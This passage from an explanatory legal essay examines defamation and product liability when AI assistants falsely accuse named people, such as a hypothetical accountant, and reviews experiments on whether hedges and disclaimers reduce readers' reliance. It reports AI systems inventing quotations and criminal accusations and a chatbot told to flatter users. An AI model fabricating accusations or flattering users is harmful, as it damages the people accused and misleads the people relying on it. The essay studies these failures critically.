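| Quote sources without writing new text | Shows a real passage about Reed or nothing | Makes the assistant much less useful, and the passage may concern another Dana Reed |
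| Block a falsehood after notice | Stops the accusation from reappearing after she complains | Comes too late for the first harm, and rewordings may slip through |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* proposed several of these in 2023. In many of Volokh's tests, most of the quotations that AI programs attributed to real people or publications were wrong. He suggested that if checking quotations proved infeasible, a program could stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, because readers take the marks to mean that the words are real.

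Volokh based the idea of rechecking on an exchange with ChatGPT. He had asked it for American law professors with criminal convictions, and it named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, it replied that there had been no such allegations. Volokh reasoned that if a user's second question can expose the error, the developer could have the program run that question before showing the answer. His example is a single exchange with an old model, and a model may retract a true statement under questioning as readily as a false one. A developer would need to test how often each happens.

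Citation checks have a firmer basis in the litigated cases. In both *Keene* and the Munich case, Google's AI Overviews linked to pages that did not contain the accusations. Checking whether a cited page supports a sentence is a much narrower task than checking whether the sentence is true. Henderson and colleagues reviewed quotes-only systems, retrieval and declining to answer, and concluded that there were ways to reduce the risk but no easy or perfect fix.

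It can also matter whether a company considered the risk at all. Volokh noticed that OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4, which discussed hate speech and advice on self-harm, did not mention libel, defamation or reputation. He cited a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury was evidence of a design defect. A developer that had tested for false accusations and rejected a filter for good reasons would be in a much better position than one that had never checked for them.

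### What changes after a complaint

Volokh's best-known proposal concerns falsehoods that someone has already reported. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* calls it notice-and-blocking. It would work roughly like this:

1. The victim tells the company what is false and how to verify it, for example by searching for a quoted article that does not exist.
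2. An employee carries out a basic check.
3. The company adds the accusation to a table of statements that its system should not show.
4. A filter compares new answers with the table and removes matches. The company does not have to retrain the model.

Volokh argues that if a company fails to filter out the accusation fairly promptly and it keeps appearing, the company is acting with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity, which would satisfy the actual malice standard. A company that took reasonable steps would avoid liability for knowing defamation even if the filter sometimes failed.

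A disclaimer does not affect this argument. Before a complaint, a developer will hardly ever know that its system is falsely accusing a particular person, which is why public figures find it so hard to prove actual malice. After a complaint, the developer knows, or can find out, and a general warning that the system makes mistakes does not cancel that knowledge.

Volokh compares the company to a newspaper reporter who must investigate when the subject of a story denies having pleaded guilty to a crime. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court found that a newspaper had purposely avoided the truth, partly because nobody there listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. Even bookshops can be liable once they know that a particular book is libellous.

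He accepts that a filter would block some harmless mentions of a person and miss some rewordings of the accusation. But he would make the company prove that filtering is impractical. He points out that its model could score near the 90th percentile on the bar exam, so it should be able to check whether an answer links a named person to an embezzlement conviction. He would not require the company to investigate when the model accurately reports what a credible source says and the subject disputes that source.

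This seems right for invented quotations, which an employee can check in minutes. A bare accusation such as the one against Reed is harder to check, because the employee would have to establish that no prosecutor anywhere had charged her. Guilty people could also send complaints to suppress true reports. A complaint about one falsehood also does little to help a developer predict the next. Starbuck is suing over outputs on subjects ranging from sexual assault to a shooting, and Adams did not know which false statements his letters to Google had identified. Several complaints about the same person might justify extra checks on every accusation against them, which would go further than a table of blocked statements.

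Someone also has to discover the falsehood before reporting it, and Reed may learn of it only after her clients have left. As another Jotwell review explains, Volokh would let private figures sue over negligent design even if the company had received no notice. That part of the theory matters more to Reed than the filter.

### Old tort law or a new duty of truthfulness

People who agree that liability should depend on a system's design disagree about whether this requires new law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks existing defamation law is enough. In his view, it makes the developer of a language model liable for a false accusation if a defective design caused it, or if the design was as good as any available but the developer learned of the accusation, had a chance to correct it, and kept publishing it.

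On this account, it does not matter that no human wrote the words. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The directory's publisher could be liable for libel even though nobody had meant to insult the shop. In his view, liability depends on whether someone was at fault and published the statement.

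Dickinson's account deliberately leaves Reed to bear the loss herself if no better design existed and nobody had complained. He regards new technology-specific laws as the greater danger, because large companies tend to shape them and they go out of date quickly. His example is an early lift regulation in Minnesota, which required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers at the University of Oxford, take the opposite view in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They describe a harm they call "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with small inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be too minor to sue over, but they argue that together the errors degrade what a society knows. They reviewed European law and found duties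 to tell the truth only in limited forms and particular sectors.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a legal duty on providers to reduce careless speech, with open and democratic processes guiding how they align models with the truth. The paper draws on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a 2013 German case about Google's autocomplete. The feature had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name, and Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act once it had notice of a specific violation.

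The proposed duty would cover errors that no one sues over, which tort law cannot. It is easier to apply to an accusation of crime, which court records usually settle, than to a disputed episode in history. A regulator enforcing it would sometimes have to decide what is true, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably prevent much of that. A narrower duty, requiring providers only to test for false statements and correct known ones, would avoid most of this difficulty.

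### The European directive on defective products

The European Union has already extended product liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines products to include software, including AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was covered. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A model released before that date stays under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new product.

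A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and labelling, its foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning after release. If the manufacturer keeps control through updates, the court can also consider what happened after release. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

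Warnings are part of a product's presentation, so they can affect how much safety people may expect. But the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, state that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive also bars companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract. An assistant's terms of use could not take away an injured person's claim, though their wording might still be relevant to whether the product was defective.

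Neither Reed nor the business owner could rely on the directive for their losses, because it compensates only some kinds of damage. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the claimant does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. It does not cover damage to reputation, and its recitals exclude purely financial loss as a basis for a claim. Someone with an injury like the Florida pastor's would have a better chance.

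Even then, the developer has a serious argument. The recitals state that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its assistant's answers to that column. The injured person could reply that the claim concerns the software that generated the advice, and that the new directive expressly covers software. National courts will have to decide, probably with further guidance from the Court of Justice.

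### Proving that a safer design existed

Design claims are expensive because a plaintiff usually needs experts to propose an alternative, show that it would have worked and estimate its cost, and most of the relevant test results belong to the developer. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A small accounting practice could easily spend more on such evidence than it lost. The European directive partly addresses this problem by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. Reed would have no equivalent presumption in an ordinary American libel suit, although she could request documents during discovery.

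The National Law Review also expects developers to argue that nobody can trace a particular sentence to a particular engineering choice, since there is often no precise explanation for a model's output. This is a good objection to a claim that the developer trained the model badly, but a weaker one to a claim that the developer left out a check on the finished answer, because a plaintiff can identify a missing citation check without explaining why the model wrote the false sentence. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* takes this approach to the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, treating the lack of a mechanism for refusing to give legal advice as the specific defect.

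Another worry is that judges will ask only whether a developer did what its competitors do. American law does not limit them to that question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radio receivers sailed into a storm and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owners responsible, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Dickinson cites a 1905 treatise on lifts for the same point. In practice, though, a jury will more readily believe that a precaution is feasible if at least one developer already uses it.

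Volokh also considered a more basic objection, that courts should limit negligent-design claims to physical harm. On this argument, society accepts design claims against carmakers because crashes injure and kill people, but damage to a reputation is less serious. The Volokh Conspiracy noted that the First Amendment could support this argument, even though the Supreme Court has allowed some private people to sue for negligent defamation. But that rule already lets Reed sue a newspaper that carelessly accused her. Exempting an AI developer from the same duty would require a reason to tolerate its carelessness more than a newspaper's.

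### Whether an AI answer is a product

American courts have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as tools, much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. Many people use AI assistants as tools too, although the answers are text, like the encyclopedia's entries.

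The leading ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving the chatbot human mannerisms.

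Reed's case would be hard to place under Conway's distinction between an app's features and the expressions within it. A missing age check is plainly a feature. A missing check on accusations is one too, but it harms Reed only through a sentence, which a defendant would call an expression within the app. Supporters can answer that the harmful conversations in *Garcia* also consisted of words, and that Conway allowed the claims because the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

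No higher court reviewed her reasoning. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI had settled. Scenarica notes in the newsletter article *The Warning Label* that this ended the case before an appeal court could consider it.

The rulings of 2026 have mostly been about procedure. On 3 February, Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, ordered that suits against OpenAI in California be coordinated. The National Law Review counts twelve, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge in the same state declined to pause a similar suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, while the state cases went ahead. Neither ruling settled whether ChatGPT's answers are products. Mealey's *Product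 Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) describes a May motion in which Google raised that question directly, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability.

Plaintiffs may be able to avoid the question by suing for negligence. In California's social media litigation, a trial judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. For someone in Reed's position, negligence would be the only realistic claim even if every court agreed that an assistant was a product. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) discusses a ruling that New York product liability law requires a physical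 injury.

The First Amendment is a separate obstacle. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, and FIRE criticised her analysis as cursory. Lawfare points out that people at AI companies choose training data and safeguards in ways that guide what a model writes, so their design choices may be expressive. If higher courts agree, claims over a chatbot's personality or opinions will become much harder. Claims over a false accusation of crime could still succeed, because The Volokh Conspiracy would give AI output only the same protection as *The New York Times*, which can be liable for libel.

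### How the position applies to Dana Reed

On this view, Reed's lawyers would ask the same questions about the bare sentence, the footer version and the "may be wrong" version: whether the assistant searched for a source, what it found, and whether the developer had any check on accusations against named people. The footer and the hedge would be modest evidence of care. They might matter more if the developer could show that no check would have worked.

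"Could not open" is worse for the developer because it suggests that the system detected a failed retrieval and carried on. If the logs confirm this, Reed can point to a simple alternative, which is to end the answer at "I could not open the court record".

Supporters of the design view and people who favour specific warnings disagree most sharply about the "guessing" answer. Those who favour specific warnings would protect it because it tells the user that there is no evidence. Supporters of the design view would ask why the developer let the system accuse anyone when it had found no record and had only a similar name to go on. The more accurately the hedge describes the weakness, the more it suggests that the developer could have prevented the accusation. But a model can invent an explanation as easily as a fact, so "I found no record" does not prove that it searched, and Reed would again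 need the logs to find out.

Most of the safer designs aim to make the assistant refuse, at least when it has no reliable source. A developer would still have to make sure the assistant didn't refuse so often that users could no longer learn about real convictions.

Reed could also lose under this approach even if the sentence had no hedge. Suppose the developer checked citations, ran accusations through a second test, measured how many false ones got through and blocked each one after a complaint. If the sentence about Reed was a rare failure that no reasonable precaution would have caught, the developer was not negligent, and she would have to bear the loss of her clients. After she complained, the developer would have to block the accusation, and her case would be much stronger if it appeared again.

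The business owner's claim still depends on the warning, because proving that the system was poorly designed would not show that it was reasonable to rely on a hedged answer.

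## Whether readers discount a false statement that carries a hedge

The argument for a shield depends on readers discounting a hedged accusation so heavily that it does little harm, while the argument against it depends on readers still believing the accusation or at least acting on it. Researchers have tested related questions since about 1980, but the experiments on AI mostly use medical questions, trivia and puzzles, and those on accusations mostly use news reports. Neither kind reproduces the situation of the business owner reading about Dana Reed, so applying the results to Reed takes some guesswork.

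Readers can also react to a hedge in different ways. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still act on it. Nearly every study the paper reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. Reliance matters most for Reed, because she loses the work if the owner acts on the false statement, even if the owner doubts it.

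### Doubt about a particular answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For two of those groups, they added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

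| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Reported searching the web themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence and willingness to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these when the researchers compared whole groups. Neither kind clearly changed how often people clicked the AI's source links. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, 34% of participants reported doing their own search, compared with 23% for other answers. Even the higher figure is far below the 93% who searched when they had no AI answer.

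On the questions the AI got wrong, about 35% of participants without the AI answered incorrectly, compared with 67% of those who used it and never saw a hedge. When the AI's wrong answer carried a first-person hedge, 48% of participants still gave that answer, and 52% did when the hedge was impersonal. The hedges therefore removed a good part of the AI's influence, but not all of it. This analysis was exploratory, and because the researchers had placed the hedges at random, the hedges also made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

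*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much larger effects. It asked people to choose between relying on a model's answer to a trivia question and looking the answer up, and varied the words that introduced the model's answer.

| Introduction to the answer | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I may not be entirely correct, maybe it's" | 4% |
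| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These numbers are the best experimental support for a shield. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be chance. The phrase in the 4% row closely resembles "I may be wrong, but Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement". An important difference is that the trivia answer followed a "maybe", while the accusation against Reed is stated flatly after the opening words.

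The two experiments probably had different results because they gave people different choices. The trivia task let people look the answer up instead of trusting the model, and those who read a hedge did so. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer yes or no, and many stayed with the AI's answer. The owner's situation is in between, because the owner doesn't have to reach a judgment about Reed but does have to hire somebody.

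A longer answer can offset the effect of a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered their estimates considerably. Longer explanations raised them, although people who read the longer versions were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers might therefore be more likely to believe a hedged, fabricated accusation if it includes dates, a court and a sum of money.

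When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, readers became better at recognising which answers were likely to be wrong. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most of them did not know enough to find a better one. The owner would have the same problem, because doubting the accusation does not reveal whether it is true.

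Showing people an AI's numerical confidence has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which displaying an AI's confidence score improved people's performance at classifying text and answering questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which it did not lead to better decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received no explanation rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low, a difference that is unlikely to change many decisions.

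### General warnings

The evidence for standing disclaimers is much weaker. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the notice that ChatGPT displayed, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either a neutral article or a one-sided, AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics. The one-sided article changed readers' opinions about tax policy by about as much with the notice as without it, and the notice did not significantly reduce their trust in AI.

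A 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce false and biased text lowered readers' trust, but the article influenced them just as much. Surveys showing that the public distrusts chatbots may therefore be weak evidence that people discount what chatbots write. However, this result concerns agreement with an economic argument, and readers may find it easier to set aside a factual claim about a person.

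Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. This is weaker evidence that such warnings fail than the title suggests, because the students rarely switched even without the warning, leaving little room for it to reduce switching, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds.

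A specific warning can change people's opinion of a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust and made the chatbot seem less objective. It did not reliably reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The results do not rule out a small effect, and flattery may be harder to resist than a false fact about a stranger. Ibrahim and colleagues treat the effect of warnings about hallucinations as an open question.

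*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the main evidence on the other side. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group did better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and the reminder worked better than highlighting the words the model was least sure of. The reminder did not bring the same improvement on the bean estimates.

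The difference between the tasks may explain the result. A logic question contains everything needed to check the advice, and the participants had already worked through it themselves. No one can count the hidden beans in a photograph of a jar. "Dana Reed was charged with embezzlement in 2021" is more like the jar, because nothing in the sentence helps the reader test it. A reminder may work best for users who already have the means to check, as Riehl did in *Walters*.

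### Whether repetition weakens a warning

Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues saw the reminder four times, in a session that typically took about ten minutes. Real users see the same footer under every answer for months. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their reminder might stop working in long-term use because people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded, which they call alarm fatigue.

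In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that AI users already treat disclaimers as background text. In a survey of 52 people, moving or enlarging the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much respondents said it influenced them. But those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 for small print, so the question was probably a poor measure. The survey also did not vary how often people had seen the warning. One respondent, however, said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy.

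It is still reasonable to expect users to pay less attention over time to a notice that appears under thousands of correct answers. But none of these experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary use, so they don't show how quickly the notice's effect fades or whether a more varied in-line hedge would work for longer. If a developer has records of users' behaviour before and after their first few hundred answers, those records would be better evidence than these published experiments.

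### Warnings that identify the weakness

Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Cues that directed people to a particular problem worked better. For example, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

According to the review, explicit statements that no source data exist have also changed behaviour. One study it covers tested these statements on AI-generated customers used in product research, which invented answers to questions they had no data on. This cue is the closest match to the "guessing" answer about Reed. But an owner may fear losing a great deal by ignoring an accusation of embezzlement, while a product researcher risks little if they disregard an invented preference.

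According to Blanchard and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in a large experiment that people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when its explanation contained visible inconsistencies or when it cited sources. An explanation with neither made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. In the "could not open" answer, a user who notices that the assistant has described a record it could not open may therefore become suspicious. But the contradiction has to be noticeable, and the Reed answer does not rule out that the assistant learned of the charge elsewhere.

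A full correction works better than a caution. In a second experiment with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues followed a misleading article with 77 words stating that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and describing common criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence, but readers' opinions became statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments only when the researchers added a passage about the unreliability of AI. None of the hedges in the Reed answers amounts to a correction, since even "guessing" leaves open whether she was charged.

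### How often people check

A hedge could also help Reed by prompting the owner to check a court register, but data from ordinary searches suggest that few people investigate an AI answer on the spot. Pew Research Center analysed browsing data shared by 900 American adults. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. People clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They opened a source cited in the summary about 1% of the time.

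That does not mean 99% believed what they read. Many searches are about trivial matters that nobody would check, and someone worried about an accountant might take more care. Browsing records also don't show what people thought or whether they telephoned anyone. In the Munich case, Google assumed that links under a summary routinely lead to checking. The judges considered this beside the point, but the browsing records are evidence against it.

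People check more in experiments that give them fact-checking tools. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used such a tool at least once, but some still accepted wrong answers unchecked or asked the same chatbot to confirm what it had just said. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that readers who cannot check a statement will rarely withhold judgment once an AI answer is available. In one study of 310 people, participants could decline to answer any question, and every AI response was wrong. The option of consulting the AI nearly eliminated their willingness to withhold judgment. The study did not test hedges, which might have restored some of that willingness.

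### Accusations against people

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues published experiments on innuendo in headlines. Some readers saw an accusation that a man had links to the Mafia, while others saw the accusation posed as a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?"), a denial, or a neutral headline. The question damaged readers' impressions of the man almost as much as the accusation did, and the denial left a somewhat worse impression than the neutral headline. Attributing the question to a less reputable newspaper did little to weaken its effect.

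Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) proposed in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people treat a leading question as evidence for what it implies because they know speakers normally have a reason for what they ask. In *Milkovich*, the Supreme Court similarly assumed that people take an opinion to mean the speaker has a reason for it. Readers can tell how weak the reason is only from the Reed answer that uses "guessing."

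Opponents of a shield can fairly cite these experiments, but the evidence is limited. Participants read a headline and rated strangers on a scale, with no money at stake and no chance to investigate. A question in a newspaper also implies that a journalist has been investigating, which an AI system's "I may be wrong" does not.

Misinformation often continues to affect people's reasoning after they read a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* found that corrections worked much less well when a report had implied the falsehood than when it had stated it. Readers in both conditions believed the correction to a similar degree, so disbelief did not explain the difference. The "could not open" answer implies that a court record exists, and that impression may therefore be harder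 to correct than an explicit claim.

If a false claim still influences readers who have been told it is false, it will probably influence them more when they are told only that it may be false. A hedge does have the advantage of reaching readers with the claim, before they have drawn conclusions from it. Discrediting the source can also help. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) tested this with fictional events in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, and Spearing and colleagues report that pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record reduced people's reliance on its claims. A notice giving an assistant's error rate for criminal accusations would be closer to this kind of discrediting than "AI can make mistakes" is.

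### When a small suspicion is enough

A reader who discounts an accusation may still do the person just as much harm, depending on the decision, though both sides tend to assume the harm is smaller. Suppose Reed charges $1,000 a year less than the next accountant, and an embezzler would cost the owner $50,000. Hiring Reed makes financial sense only if the chance that she is an embezzler is below 2%. If a hedge lowers the owner's suspicion from 80% to 20%, the expected loss is still $10,000 and Reed still doesn't get the work. An employer who passes over a job candidate on a 20% suspicion may likewise be acting sensibly.

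Checking could change the result. If the owner could settle the matter with $50 worth of time, checking would be worthwhile, because a 20% suspicion would leave an 80% chance of saving $1,000. Checking would not be worthwhile if the next accountant charged the same as Reed. The hedge protects Reed best when she is clearly the better choice and the truth is easy to find. In other cases, it may weaken the owner's belief without reducing Reed's loss.

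By the same calculation, developers have a stronger case when readers are making low-stakes decisions. If a hedge leaves diners with a 20% suspicion that a restaurant once failed a hygiene inspection, that might not deter many of them, and the hedge could prevent most of the harm.

### Average readers and the reasonable reader

The reasonable reader is partly a standard for how people ought to read, so an experiment cannot establish by itself how a reasonable reader would respond to a hedge. About half of Kim and colleagues' participants gave a wrong answer that they had been shown with a hedge, but that figure does not show which half was being reasonable. Some may have believed the answer, and others may have chosen it as the better of two guesses.

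Experiments can test the factual claims that lawyers make about readers. The trials by Spearing and colleagues and Kıyak and colleagues do not support a developer's claim that nobody who saw a footer would take an answer seriously. *Relying on the Unreliable* is strong evidence against a plaintiff's claim that readers always ignore hedges. Randomised designs are best for these disputes because they isolate the effect of the wording. Browsing data show what people do when no researcher is questioning them, but not what they understood.

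Better-informed readers may also be misled. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Their diagnostic scores fell significantly when the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. Few judges would expect a small-business owner to be more cautious than trained doctors, although the doctors had no specific warning about the wrong suggestions.

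How much weight a court would give to evidence of how readers respond to hedges depends on the type of claim. English judges decide the meaning of an alleged libel themselves and do not normally hear evidence of how actual readers understood it. In the United States, a jury usually decides what readers understood once a judge has ruled that the words could be defamatory, so an experiment may be relevant. The share of people misled matters most directly in consumer protection, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. For Reed's case, the most useful experiment would show each version of the answer to a different group of business owners, then ask what they thought it stated about her and whether they would still hire her.

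## Whether a model's hedges track its errors, and how training shapes them

The case for protecting specific warnings assumes that an assistant can hedge its false answers more often than its true ones. Suppose it gives 1,000,000 answers about people in a year, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are false. If it hedges every answer, as a footer does, a hedged answer is false 2% of the time. If it hedges only 50,000 answers, and 12,000 of those are false, a hedged answer is false 24% of the time, and an unhedged one is false about 0.8% of the time (8,000 of 950,000).

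That is useful, but the second assistant also hedges 38,000 true answers and states 8,000 falsehoods without a hedge. If the accusation against Reed is one of those 8,000, a rule that protects good hedges doesn't protect the developer.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an assistant got 2% of its 1,000,000 answers wrong and added "there is a 2% chance this is wrong" to every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence would match its record. But nobody could use the number to decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. The third position needs discrimination, because if it required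 only calibration, an identical footer on every answer would qualify as long as it gave the correct error rate.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The selective hedge in the example scores about 0.78 because it appears on 60% of the false answers and 4% of the true ones.

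Yona and colleagues collected published scores for confidence signals extracted from models, for instance by comparing repeated answers. Most scores on realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. A hedge is either present or absent, so the graded signal it is based on usually has to score higher than the hedge. The example is therefore near the top of what these methods have achieved, and possibly beyond it.

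A model that distinguishes poorly between its correct and incorrect answers also has to withhold many correct ones to avoid errors. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that started with 25% errors had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5%. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Yona and colleagues conclude that models should often answer and express doubt, since a suitably hedged error is "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

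That is sensible for one of their examples, a question about which American television station first showed a Canadian reality series. It is less attractive when the hypothesis is that a named accountant committed a crime, which is the kind of statement the repetition rule is meant to prevent. But a developer can set different policies for different kinds of statements. Withholding half of the correct answers would ruin a general assistant, but it might be acceptable for accusations against private people.

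### Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

A model without a source cannot compare its answer with the world, but anyone can test how stable the answer is by asking again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, built a measure of honest hedging on that idea:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A second model, acting as judge, rates how decisively the answer is worded, from 0 to 1.
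3. The first model answers the question 20 more times. Its confidence is the share of those answers that do not contradict the original.
4. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence.

Suppose an assistant states flatly that Reed was charged with embezzlement, and 9 of the 20 repeat answers contradict this, so its confidence is 0.55. The flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is only 0.55. A version that began "I think, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.5 and would score 0.95. Needless hedging also lowers the score, so a model can't score well by hedging everything.

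The 2024 results are out of date, but they serve as a baseline. On a scale adjusted so that a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, five versions of Gemini and GPT scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged unless instructed to. With those instructions, the best score was 0.70 and most stayed below 0.60, because the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers that varied.

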